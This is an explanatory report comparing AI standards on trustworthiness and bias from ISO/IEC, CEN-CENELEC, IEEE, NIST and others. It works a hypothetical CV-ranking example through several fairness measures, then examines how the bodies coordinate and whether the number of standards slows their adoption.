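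| European Commission | High-risk systems | Mainly providers, through the AI Act; the standards are voluntary | Hiring tools need none; some biometric systems need an outside assessment | One standard cited; rules for hiring tools apply from December 2027 |

If a supplier advertises its hiring tool as "certified", a buyer should ask which certificate it has, because only IEEE's product certificate includes criteria for algorithmic bias in the tool itself.

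### Same words, different meanings

The next table shows each body's list of characteristics side by side. The EU's 2019 guidelines and IEEE's P8000.1 share a column because they use the same seven headings. OMG has no list.

| Subject | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | NIST | EU guidelines, P8000.1 | ACT-IAC | Where meanings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Accuracy, reliability | Validity and reliability | Part of robustness and safety | None | "Robustness" includes accuracy in the EU guidelines; ISO/IEC define the two separately |
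| Faults and attacks | Robustness, resilience, security | Security and resilience | Robustness and safety | None | |
| Physical and other harm | Safety | Safety | Robustness and safety | None | |
| Openness and reasons | Transparency | Transparency; explainability and interpretability | Transparency | Transparency, interpretability | "Transparency" means what happened in the system (NIST) or how clearly it explains a result (ACT-IAC) |
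| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility | Different words for a similar idea |
| Personal data | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | None | |
| Equal treatment | None | Fairness, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias, fairness | "Bias" has at least four meanings |
| Human control | Controllability | None | Human agency and oversight | None | |
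| Society and environment | None | None | Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | |

The term "bias" causes the most trouble. SC 42's technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By this definition, any program that sorts CVs is biased, because it treats applicants differently. The report gives the example of a university that prefers candidates with relevant qualifications, which is biased but can be fair. A policy of rejecting everyone is unbiased, but qualified candidates would call it unfair. The report therefore deals with "unwanted" bias, and leaves fairness undefined because views of it vary so much between cultures, generations and political camps.

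The IEEE working group on bias similarly distinguishes "productive" bias, which guides a system's recommendations, from harmful bias, which adds to inequality. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) also uses the term "harmful bias". ACT-IAC uses "bias" to mean influences on the people behind a system.

The European draft on bias, prEN 18283, has the most debatable wording. CEN/CENELEC's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* gives its scope as bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those two have specified for the system. The provider is the maker of the hiring tool and the deployer is the employer, so the wording leaves out the applicant. Lewis and colleagues point out that stakeholders in trustworthiness, unlike those who set quality requirements, count even if they never state their expectations.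 The scope adds "in the context of the AI Act", which presumably brings applicants back in because the Act protects their rights, but the final text should make that explicit.

A supplier's promise that a tool is "free of bias" therefore means little to a buyer unless the supplier also states which groups it compared, what measure it used and what it found.

### 150 men and 105 women

Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking program sells it to a German employer and a US federal agency, and both use it to produce shortlists. In a test on 1,000 past applications, the program shortlists 150 of 500 men and 105 of 500 women:

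ratio = (105 / 500) ÷ (150 / 500) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a program that treated men and women alike would produce one this large in only about one test in 900. But the test is too small to measure the ratio precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.87.

Whether the program is unfair depends partly on the measure. TR 24027 describes several, and the simplest is demographic parity, which compares shares of all applicants:

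P(shortlisted | woman) = P(shortlisted | man)

Equality of opportunity compares only the qualified ones:

P(shortlisted | woman, qualified) = P(shortlisted | man, qualified)

Predictive equality applies the same comparison to unqualified applicants. A program that meets both conditions has "equalized odds". Suppose 200 of the men and 110 of the women were qualified, according to managers' ratings.

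| Measure | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 150 of 500 (30%) | 105 of 500 (21%) | 9 points |
| Equality of opportunity | 120 of 200 (60%) | 66 of 110 (60%) | None |
| Predictive equality | 30 of 300 (10%) | 39 of 390 (10%) | None |

The maker could truthfully report that its program has equalized odds. It could also point out that women hold 41% of the shortlisted places but make up only 35% of the qualified applicants.

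But those managers underrated women. Suppose another 90 women were as good as the men the managers rated well, and the program shortlisted nine of them, the same 10% rate as for other poorly rated applicants. It would then have shortlisted 75 of the 200 qualified women, or 37.5%, against 60% of qualified men. The tests based on ratings missed this disparity because they treat the ratings as correct, while demographic parity detected it because it doesn't use them.

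That is also its weakness, because if fewer women in the sample were qualified, demographic parity would show a gap even if the program judged everybody correctly. TR 24027 also warns that equal shares do not guarantee equally good predictions for each group. The maker should report both kinds of measure and investigate when their results differ.

TS 12791 turns much of TR 24027 into requirements. SC 42's members voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), between June and September 2024, and the specification came out that October. The draft requires a company to compare "functional correctness", or how far the system gives correct results, between groups. A company could satisfy that clause with the two reassuring rows of the table. However, another clause requires it, where appropriate, to consider the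 possible unintended effects of labels that stand in for something unobservable, such as a manager's rating that stands in for how good a recruit really was.

### What each document has the maker do

The documents would lead the maker to respond to the 0.70 in different ways.

| Document | What the maker does with the result | Force |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24027 | Compares the gap with a margin it fixed before the test | Information only |
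| TS 12791 | Checks the result against its own criteria, explains differences in correctness and treats the risk | Requirements for anyone who claims to follow it |
| IEEE 7003 | Records the gap, the risks and its response in a "bias profile" | Requirements for anyone who claims to follow it |
| NIST SP 1270 and the risk framework | Looks for causes in people and institutions as well as data; records how it chose its measures | Voluntary guidance |
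| prEN 18283 | Assesses and treats the bias with the draft's measures | Draft; needs citation to have legal effect |
| EU guidelines of 2019 | Checks that it has a definition of fairness, a way to measure it and a procedure against unfair bias | Self-assessment |
| ACT-IAC's index | Supplies evidence for the agency's fairness score | Advice |
| OMG | Nothing | No specification on bias |

OMG came closest with its tentative 2021 plan for a model of claims and evidence about bias. Its general format for assurance cases does not include a test for bias.

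DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the bias profile in IEEE 7003 as a running record of every decision about bias over the system's life. IEEE (2025) published the standard on 24 January 2025 and offers it for free. The standard also covers how to choose validation data, state the limits within which a system works, and stop users from misreading its output, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause. A recruiter might see that the program favours applicants who play chess and wrongly conclude that chess makes people better at selling insurance.

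#### Finding the cause

Deleting the "sex" field from the CVs may do very little, because other details can act as proxies. TR 24027's examples include "Mr" or "Ms", an occupation, and the university a person attended. The report also describes a CV program that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages people who took time off to care for relatives. For generative systems, TS 12791's final draft also suggests changing only the information about a person's group and checking whether the result changes. If the maker's program uses a language model, staff could submit the same CV as "Ms Weber" and "Mr Weber" and compare the ranks.

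The maker still needs to know which people in the data are women to run the test. Under the final draft, the maker keeps this information out of the training features but attaches it to the records as metadata, as in the draft's example of a credit-rating system.

TR 24027 also recommends looking at combinations of attributes, since a program can be unbiased on sex and on race separately but biased against women of one racial group. These combined groups can quickly become too small for precise estimates. If the test included 40 women of Turkish origin and the program shortlisted six, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%. A German employer would also have to meet the AI Act's "strictly necessary" condition for using data about ethnic origin.

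NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (SP 1270, 2022) covers causes of bias beyond data and algorithms. In its announcement of the report, NIST attributes a great deal of AI bias to human and institutional causes. Better training data would do little to help if recruiters at the agency skip past women on a fair shortlist, or if the job advertisement discourages women from applying. The maker's test would miss the recruiters' behaviour because it stops at the shortlist. The final draft of TS 12791 addresses some of this, since it requires a test of the whole system and, where appropriate, tests with users.

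#### Choosing a lawful remedy

Suppose the program gives points for unbroken employment, and removing them raises the number of women on the shortlist from 105 to 123 while the number of men stays at 150. The ratio is then 0.82. The maker would have to check that being shortlisted still predicts good work, but this remedy applies the same rule to every applicant.

Another remedy in TR 24027 is to use a different decision threshold for each group. For example, the maker could shortlist men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 66. NIST warns in its Playbook that techniques relying on demographic information could conflict with US bans on intentional discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by sex on employment tests, so this remedy would probably be illegal for the federal agency, one of the maker's two customers. TR 24027 advises companies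 to identify the laws that apply before they start, but an engineer who turns straight to the list of techniques could miss that advice.

#### Telling the customers

If the program is correct less often for women than for men, the final draft of TS 12791 requires the maker to tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The maker must also give buyers information about anything in the system that can affect unwanted bias, and justify whatever it withholds. TR 24027 similarly advises that recruiters should know where a tool has shown unwanted bias. The documents agree well on this, and one honest page with the table of three measures would cover much of what each calls for.

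### No pass mark

None of these documents appears to set a ratio or gap that a program must meet. Under TR 24027, the company chooses the allowable difference, called "delta". Under the final draft of TS 12791, the company sets its own tolerances before the evaluation, expresses criteria for outputs as numbers and justifies them in writing. IEEE's description of 7003 mentions criteria for choosing validation data but no limit for the results. The scope of prEN 18283 covers measures and requirements but doesn't mention a threshold, though the final text could include one.

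The rule on timing in TS 12791 is useful because it stops a maker from loosening its limit to make a program pass. If the maker wrote down 0.80 in advance, a program that scores 0.70 fails, and the maker cannot then lower the limit to 0.65. But a maker that chose 0.65 from the start, with a plausible reason, would pass. The draft also requires the company to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied. That would expose a limit set by the sales department alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the company invited any applicants to take part.

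The best-known numerical threshold for bias comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures, issued in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. NIST quotes the rule in SP 1270 as an example from the law, without adopting it as a limit for AI systems.

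At 0.70, the program falls short of the 0.80 threshold. Fifteen more women on the shortlist would bring it to exactly 0.80. An employer that falls short can still defend its selection method by showing that it is related to the job, and a gap small enough to pass can still be unlawful.

A fixed ratio can also mislead in very small or very large tests:

| Test | Men | Women | Ratio | Could it be chance? |
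|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.67 | Easily |
| The maker's | 150 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 0.70 | Very unlikely |
| Large | 15,000 of 50,000 | 14,500 of 50,000 | 0.97 | Very unlikely |

The small test fails the four-fifths rule, possibly by chance, while the large one passes even though the gap is almost certainly real. US courts disagree about such cases. According to NIST, some federal appeals courts require a plaintiff to show that a gap is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, while others have rejected the second requirement.

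A limit on the difference between rates can give yet another result. After the maker's fix, the rates are 30% and 24.6%, which pass the four-fifths rule but would fail a limit of five percentage points. For a very popular job, rates of 3% and 2% would fail the four-fifths rule but pass the five-point limit. A five-point limit alone would be nearly useless for jobs with thousands of applicants, so the committees have a good reason for not picking a number. They could still require companies to report the ratio, the difference and the confidence interval together.

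The rule's practical weight also changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against unequal effects. He could not repeal the act of Congress that lets applicants sue over such effects, so the agency's lawyers may care about the 0.70 ratio even if enforcement officials do not. German law also bans unequal effects that an employer cannot justify, but it sets no fixed ratio. The maker may mention the rough American benchmark to the German employer, but that benchmark would not protect either of them in a German court.

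### Which work the maker has to repeat

It would be easy to conclude that seven sets of documents mean seven bias projects. A rough count of the tasks gives a better picture. The maker can do these seven once:

| Task | Documents it serves |
|---|---|
| State what the program is for and where it will operate | TS 12791, IEEE 7003, NIST's framework |
| Identify the people it could affect | TR 24027, TS 12791, IEEE 7003 |
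| Trace the data and check whom it represents | TR 24027, TS 12791, IEEE 7003, the AI Act |
| Attach applicants' sex to the test records | TS 12791, and every comparison between men and women |
| Choose the measures and record the reasons | TR 24027, TS 12791, NIST's Playbook, the EU guidelines |
| Find the cause of the gap and design a remedy | TR 24027, TS 12791, IEEE 7003, the AI Act |
| Decide what will trigger another test | TS 12791, IEEE 7003, NIST's framework |

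The maker can satisfy both the Playbook and the final draft of TS 12791 with one record of measures. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from an American privacy group, lists the Playbook's suggestion that companies also document measures they considered but did not use. TS 12791's final draft requires only the reasons for the chosen ones. If the maker follows the Playbook's fuller version, a reader can also see whether it dropped demographic parity because of the awkward result.

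Applying TS 12791 does require reading other standards. The final draft calls for a test plan that follows the software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 and a data quality check under ISO/IEC 5259-4, but a company with a decent testing department will already do much of this. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) maps how the bias documents connect to others on data, testing, risk and vocabulary, with TR 24027 supplying the terms and measures.

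Five tasks need repeating for the two customers:

| Task | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test on suitable data | The employer's applicants and jobs | The agency's applicants and jobs |
| Justify the acceptable gap | No fixed ratio | Four-fifths as a benchmark |
| Check that the remedy is lawful | German and EU law | Ban on separate cut-off scores |
| Get approval | The maker assesses itself under the AI Act | Independent review, if the agency classes the program as high-impact |
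| Write up the result | Technical file for the AI Act | The agency's own records, plus an ACT-IAC score if it wants one |

Dividing the tasks more finely would change the count but not the reasons for the repetition. The write-up is the only task repeated mainly because several bodies have published documents, and it grows further if the maker also wants an IEEE bias profile and a TS 12791 test report. The other four tasks would remain even if all six bodies adopted a single text. German and American applicants have different careers, and the final draft of TS 12791 warns that a system can become more or less biased when it moves to a new population. Legislators and courts would have to remove the legal differences, since standards committees cannot.

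## How the bodies coordinate and reuse one another's work

Standards committees can at least avoid writing the same document twice. The most thorough way is to publish one text under several numbers.

### One text, several numbers

IEEE's standard on ethical design, IEEE 7000, is also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, so a company that follows one edition also follows the other. IEEE finished the text in 2021. JTC 1's committee on software and systems engineering then put it to a vote of its member countries under a fast-track agreement between ISO and IEEE, and ISO published it in 2022.

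The vote gave the method the backing of national bodies, which IEEE's own ballot had not given it, but it came too late for those bodies to change much. The new number also places the standard in a series on system life cycles, outside SC 42, so a company that searches only SC 42's catalogue will miss it.

CEN can adopt ISO texts under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC can adopt IEC texts under the Frankfurt Agreement. The partners plan new work together and can vote in parallel, so that one draft becomes both an international and a European standard. SC 42's logging standard already has a European draft number, prEN ISO/IEC 24970.

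CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a text years after its international publication, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001. CENELEC (2026) listed the European edition among its publications for March 2026. National bodies then issued their own editions. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish ones, all with the same content.

The table lists the AI texts that JTC 21 has adopted or is adopting. It is based mainly on two online catalogues, iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* and Genorma's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

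| ISO/IEC text | Subject | European edition |
|---|---|---|
| 22989 | AI vocabulary | Published |
| 23053 | Parts of a machine learning system | Published |
| 23894 | Guidance on risk | Published February 2024 |
| 8183 | Stages in the life of data | Published |
| 25059 | Quality model | Published |
| 42001 | Management system | Published March 2026 |
| TR 24027 | Bias: concepts and measures | Published 2023 |
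| TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | Published |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Published |
| 12792 | Transparency | Listed as a draft |
| 5259, several parts | Data quality | Listed as drafts |

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents, according to Portail Qualité, so at least half were international texts. Most of the nine international texts contain vocabulary, background or guidance, and none creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Where the Act imposes duties, JTC 21 has tended to write its own text as well. It did so for risk and quality management, and is doing so for bias even though it has adopted both of SC 42's documents on bias.

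### What a crosswalk match proves

NIST offers crosswalks that show where its AI Risk Management Framework overlaps with other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. Each row places part of the framework beside the other document's clauses on the same subject. The illustrative row below uses that format and paraphrases the two texts on testing.

| NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Work in common |
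|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.5: demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results hold in other conditions | Control A.6.2.4: define and document how to test the system, with criteria for using the tests | A test plan, criteria and results |

A match means that the two texts overlap. If E(x) stands for all the evidence that would satisfy text x, a match tells the reader that

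E(Measure 2.5) ∩ E(A.6.2.4) ≠ ∅

In words, at least some evidence could serve both. It does not follow that all the evidence for one will satisfy the other.

The maker of the CV-ranking program could satisfy an auditor on A.6.2.4 with its fairness test. That test would not help it meet Measure 2.5, because a program can treat men and women alike and still pick poor recruits. The maker would do better to start from Measure 2.5, because a documented test of whether the rankings predict job performance, with criteria set in advance, would also cover much of A.6.2.4.

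Also, if one item matches a second and the second matches a third, the first does not necessarily match the third. The maker might trace its NIST test to A.6.2.4, then use the annex in the enquiry draft of EN 18286 to trace A.6.2.4 to the European clause on testing. But EN 18286 calls for tests against requirements drawn from the AI Act, and a test of how well the program predicts sales performance may cover none of them.

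In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) recommends crosswalks as one remedy for the overlap between AI standards. Crosswalks take little work to produce and serve well as a list of places to look for reusable evidence, but they need upkeep. If NIST's revision of its framework drops or renumbers a category, someone will have to correct every row that refers to it.

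### Liaisons, an inventory and a database

Crosswalks compare finished texts, but committees need to know about each other's projects much earlier to prevent duplication. One way they learn is through liaisons, which are people or organisations that follow another group's work and report back. According to the European Commission, SC 42 had more than 30 active liaisons with other committees and organisations by about 2022.

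JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, also has a working group on trustworthiness in all kinds of information technology. The group has 124 members from 20 countries, with liaisons from bodies such as the World Economic Forum and the European Commission (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). It keeps an inventory of relevant work inside and outside ISO and IEC, including a "heat map" of how far each committee deals with trustworthiness, based on the committees' own reports.

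The advisory group that built the first version in 2019 used what it learned to address a possible overlap. JTC 1's security committee was voting on a project for an ontology of trustworthiness, a formal map of the concepts and how they relate. The advisory group recommended that the new working group take over the project if it passed, because many committees would need the result. The working group's projects now include an ontology.

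But the group can only offer guidance, and documents for a particular field, such as AI, are outside its remit. It also has trouble keeping its own texts consistent. In 2026 it set up a subgroup to look for gaps in vocabulary between its projects.

ISO and IEC also share lists of proposed projects with ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. In February, ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) listed proposals on subjects from printer toner to ceramics for fuel cells, with a contact for each. A committee that notices an overlap can raise it before the countries decide on the proposal.

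People who use standards can now consult the AI Standards Exchange Database, which was launched in Geneva in 2025. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it includes standards from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, and other international and regional bodies were considering joining. A buyer could use the database to find both IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 on bias, but would have to read them to learn that they specify different records.

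### The Commission's study of IEEE standards

CEN and CENELEC have standing agreements with ISO and IEC but nothing as direct with IEEE. The Commission's JRC therefore examined whether IEEE's work could help with the AI Act. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed five IEEE standards and drafts and three sets of certification criteria.

Two experts assessed each document separately and then agreed on a result. For each relevant article of the proposed Act, they gave a score between 0 and 1, which was roughly

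score = breadth of coverage × depth of coverage

A standard that covered half of an article, at 60% of the ideal level of detail, would score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The authors warned readers not to rely on the scores alone. Bias, for example, matters to many of the Act's requirements but has no article of its own, so a good standard on bias could score poorly. A second group of experts then compared the most promising documents with ISO and IEC's work.

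The study recommended three of the eight in particular. The next table sets the advice beside what JTC 21 has done since.

| IEEE document | What the study recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | Use it for risk management, with European values and later stages of a system's life added | JTC 21 drafted its own text, prEN 18228 |
| 7001, transparency | Use parts of it for record-keeping and human oversight | JTC 21 drafted its own texts; the one on logging refers to SC 42's standard |
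| 7003, bias | Find a way to use it, since SC 42's text was far behind | JTC 21 adopted SC 42's texts and drafted prEN 18283 |

The main JTC 21 documents that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 include no IEEE standards. The drafters may still have borrowed ideas from IEEE, but outsiders cannot easily check because the working documents are confidential.

The advice on bias went out of date. At the time of the study, IEEE had a fairly complete draft of 7003, while SC 42's TS 12791 was "little more than an outline". But SC 42 published TS 12791 in October 2024, three months before IEEE published 7003. JTC 21 could then adopt a finished text through a route it already used, so it no longer had the main reason for turning to IEEE.

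The study also suggested putting IEEE's material on bias and record-keeping into a single European standard on trustworthiness. That project has since been split into parts. In November 2025 Portail Qualité listed two, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, and the list no longer included the part on accuracy and robustness.

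IEEE 7000 had the best chance of adoption. Soler Garrido and colleagues praised it for helping engineers derive traceable product requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 mostly gave organisations advice. They also expected ISO's adoption of IEEE 7000 to make European adoption easier, but CEN does not seem to have adopted it. One obstacle is that IEEE 7000 lets each team choose and rank its own values, while the AI Act already gives priority to health, safety and fundamental rights.

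### The American plan

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* set out the United States' approach in July 2024, under President Biden's order on AI. It is addressed to companies, universities and charities as well as federal agencies, and it groups topics into three tiers.

| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready for standards | Terminology, testing, risk management, security and privacy, transparency about systems and data, origins of digital content, incident response, training data |
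| Needs more scientific work first | Energy use, conformity assessment, datasets for testing |
| Needs foundational research | Explainability, how people and AI make decisions together |

Other bodies did not follow this order. SC 42 published TS 6254, its specification on explainability, in 2025, although NIST had put the subject in the last tier. The JRC study raised similar doubts about a draft of TS 6254, because some of its methods might produce explanations that did not reflect how the system had reached its decision.

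NIST had 180 days to report to the president on what the government had done under the plan. That put the deadline at about 21 January 2025, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

Much of the technical programme has continued anyway. NIST's two zero drafts, on documentation and testing, both cover first-tier subjects. The government still prefers voluntary, industry-led standards, and NIST still works through international committees.

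The diplomatic side has changed more. In the plan, NIST wanted standards that people would see as neutral, "without favoring specific nations", and recommended helping more countries take part. The Department of Commerce now wants the United States to dominate international AI standards. The US Agency for International Development, which helped prepare the plan, stopped running aid programmes in July 2025.

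### Where coordination fails

Around 2022, the European Commission asked standards bodies to avoid "overlap or unnecessary duplication of efforts". The Commission's own legal conditions later made some duplication unavoidable. JTC 21 initially aimed to support SC 42's work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). ETUC reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

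A joint project would have given countries outside the EU a say in texts meant to carry legal weight within the EU, and those countries had no reason to accept definitions taken from the AI Act. Refusing a joint project was therefore sensible, but companies that sell in several regions now have more to read. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that Europe needed its own standards but should align them with international ones (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

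Copyright causes problems that better planning could avoid. A 2021 JRC study covered about 140 documents from several bodies, but the JRC could not review IEEE's in detail because it did not have the complete texts. IEEE supplied them for the 2023 study, but by then JTC 21 had already chosen its first SC 42 standards for adoption.

Price has a similar effect on companies. Intertek Inform's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists the 51-page Irish edition at 165.51 Australian dollars. A large company will hardly notice the expense, but a small one may need several standards, and could pay twice for the same text if it doesn't realise that the Irish and international editions match. A free crosswalk can also refer the reader to clauses in a standard that costs money. NIST's own publications are free, so a committee in any country can read and comment on them.

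Some of the bodies also compete. Schiff argues that whoever sets the technical benchmarks gains power over how AI develops, so governments and standards bodies have an incentive to lead instead of adopting someone else's text. That incentive fits China's count of the standards it has led and American talk of dominance. It explains less about JTC 21, which has adopted plenty of SC 42's work.

Coordination depends on a small number of people. The JTC 1 trustworthiness group lists ten people as liaisons to other committees and organisations, and six of them have at least one other listed role, such as editing one of the group's projects or representing it on a second committee. Josep Soler Garrido, lead author of the JRC study of IEEE standards, is one of the Commission's two liaisons to the group.

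This overlap is useful because someone who has read eight IEEE documents closely can tell an ISO group when it is about to repeat one of them. But these experts have limited time. Luxembourg's national AI committee had 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. It follows both SC 42 and JTC 21, which together had 83 unfinished projects, or about three per delegate even if no two delegates follow the same one.

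In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) identify unequal participation and influence in the committees as a problem for AI providers. Kilian runs a company that tests AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Commission has acknowledged the same problem.

A group that relies on a few people can also stall when one of them leaves. The convenor of the JTC 1 trustworthiness group announced their resignation just before its September 2026 meeting, and the call for a successor is not due until spring 2027. Meanwhile, the group's overview of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, has to pass its enquiry stage.

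## Does the number of standards slow their adoption?

Despite this coordination, companies face a long list of documents. Schiff counted 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub's catalogue, although some are successive versions of the same standard. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a column for the professional association IAPP, that a Canadian database lists 420. Both include older standards on data, privacy and cybersecurity that were not written for AI.

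Critics say that the number of standards discourages companies from adopting them. This criticism combines four complaints, and each, if true, would lead companies to behave differently.

| Complaint | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Duplicated work | A company repeats tests or paperwork because two documents each ask for them |
| Uncertainty | Companies that want a standard put off choosing, or choose one that doesn't serve them |
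| Waiting | Companies hold back until a text is final, then adopt it |
| Cost to small firms | Small firms fall further behind large ones as documents multiply |

Companies may also ignore standards for reasons unrelated to how many there are, so low adoption would not prove any of the four.

### How many organisations use AI standards

The most direct evidence comes from Roberts and Ziosi's interviews with 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). The interviewees included people who write standards, work on competing documents, or use standards in companies and governments. Roberts and Ziosi reported low adoption, with ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the exceptions. The study concentrated on fairness in large language models and chose its interviewees for variety, so it cannot give an adoption rate. Roberts and Ziosi also noted that no public dataset recorded who was adopting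 which standard.

In its 2025 governance report, ITU similarly describes adoption of formal AI standards as "the exception rather than the rule", citing Roberts and Ziosi, so the report is not a second source for the claim.

The data improved in October 2026, when the ISO Survey, a yearly count of certificates for management system standards, covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026). Global ACI is an international association of accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers.

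| Standard | Valid certificates on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality | 1,611,729 |
| ISO 14001, environment | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001, health and safety at work | 599,532 |
| All others in the survey, including ISO/IEC 42001 | About 330,000 |

The last row is the survey's total of 3.28 million minus the other three rows. Information security probably makes up a good part of it, since ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates a year earlier, according to *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025), an infographic from Global STD, a company that sells certification. Few certifiers were accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the end of 2025, so its share of the 330,000 is probably small.

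The survey does not count companies that follow a standard without a certificate, or certificates from certifiers without recognised accreditation. It also cannot cover NIST's framework, which has no certificate. A questionnaire could cover the framework, but it would rely on companies' own reports, and a company might say it uses the framework whether it has worked through all 72 subcategories or only held one meeting about it.

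Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was an early adopter of ISO/IEC 42001. It announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A company that size can assign a whole team to certification, so its success is weak evidence that smaller companies could do the same. In March 2026, BSI (2026) described "rapidly growing global demand" for AI audits, but BSI sells those audits and did not quantify the growth.

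It is also hard to say how many companies ought to have a certificate. In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises used AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an article from the Estonian standards body EVS. But a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts hardly needs an AI management system. A fairer count would include only companies whose AI could do serious harm, such as makers of hiring tools. Those companies cannot be identified from figures sorted by country and industry, like those in Global STD's infographic.

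### The case against so many documents

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said overlap was one reason for low adoption. Industry groups and government institutes publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that serve much the same purpose as the formal bodies' standards. Interviewees described a general sense of being overwhelmed. Roberts and Ziosi add that fragmentation allows "forum shopping", in which a company picks the body whose rules suit it best.

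Schiff warns of "decision paralysis" and argues that the confusion continues inside companies. Risk managers may prefer NIST's framework, ethics staff may prefer IEEE 7010 on wellbeing, and data scientists may want a narrow technical test for bias. The company can end up with three programmes that don't fit together. Standards also refer to other standards, which in turn refer to more. Schiff calls this a "rabbit hole" and thinks many organisations never follow all the references.

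The International Chamber of Commerce warns that duplicate and conflicting standards raise the cost of doing business. It blames both standards bodies that start new projects on new trends when small changes to an existing standard would do, and participants who use the committees to pursue their own policy or trade interests. The Chamber represents businesses and wants governments to rely on market-driven standards, so it has an interest in this argument. It admits that it is unclear whether the bodies' different terms will lead to significant differences in practice.

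All of this is plausible, but neither Schiff nor the Chamber measured how many companies gave up or waited because of it.

Duplicated work seems to be a smaller problem than you would expect from the length of the list. In the bias example, only one of the maker's five repeated tasks was repeated mainly because of the number of documents. But that was a rough count for one product, and a company that wants several certificates would also need several audits.

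There is a better case that uncertainty about which standard to follow slows adoption, and Schiff's own chapter provides some evidence. It suggests that following ISO/IEC 42001 may create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the Commission later cited EN 18286 instead. A software company with twelve employees is at least as likely to choose the wrong standard as a specialist in AI standards.

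### When it pays to wait

Suppose the maker of the CV program has decided to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate eventually, at a cost C, and is wondering whether to wait a year. There is a probability p that its customers or regulators will turn out to want a different document. In that case the maker can reuse a share r of its work and wastes the rest:

expected waste = p × (1 − r) × C

If p is one half, the certificate costs €100,000 and the maker can reuse 70% of the work, then the expected waste is 0.5 × 0.3 × €100,000 = €15,000. Waiting avoids that loss but gives up what the maker would gain from having the certificate a year sooner. If having it sooner would win a contract with a profit of €20,000, the maker should go ahead.

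Competing documents raise p. Crosswalks and shared clauses raise r by helping the maker find work it can reuse. If the standards bodies settled their differences and p fell to 0.1, the expected waste would be €3,000.

But a maker whose customers never ask for a certificate wouldn't gain a €20,000 contract by getting one. Unless it expects the standard to improve its product, it won't spend the €100,000, even if there is only one AI standard. Fragmentation should therefore matter most to companies that already have a reason to adopt a standard.

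Fixed costs are harder on small firms. A cost of €100,000 is 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 million and 0.01% for one that takes in €1 billion. This gap would exist with a single standard, and each extra document a small firm has to buy, read and apply widens it. The Chamber argues that international standards can help small firms by giving them one approach that satisfies both customers and regulators.

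The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system. The Act had allowed this only for the very smallest companies. The change cuts smaller companies' costs without reducing the number of standards.

### The case for many documents

Any one company can ignore most of the 517 entries. For example, a company that makes hiring software does not need ITU's standard for rating the "intelligence" of 5G network equipment.

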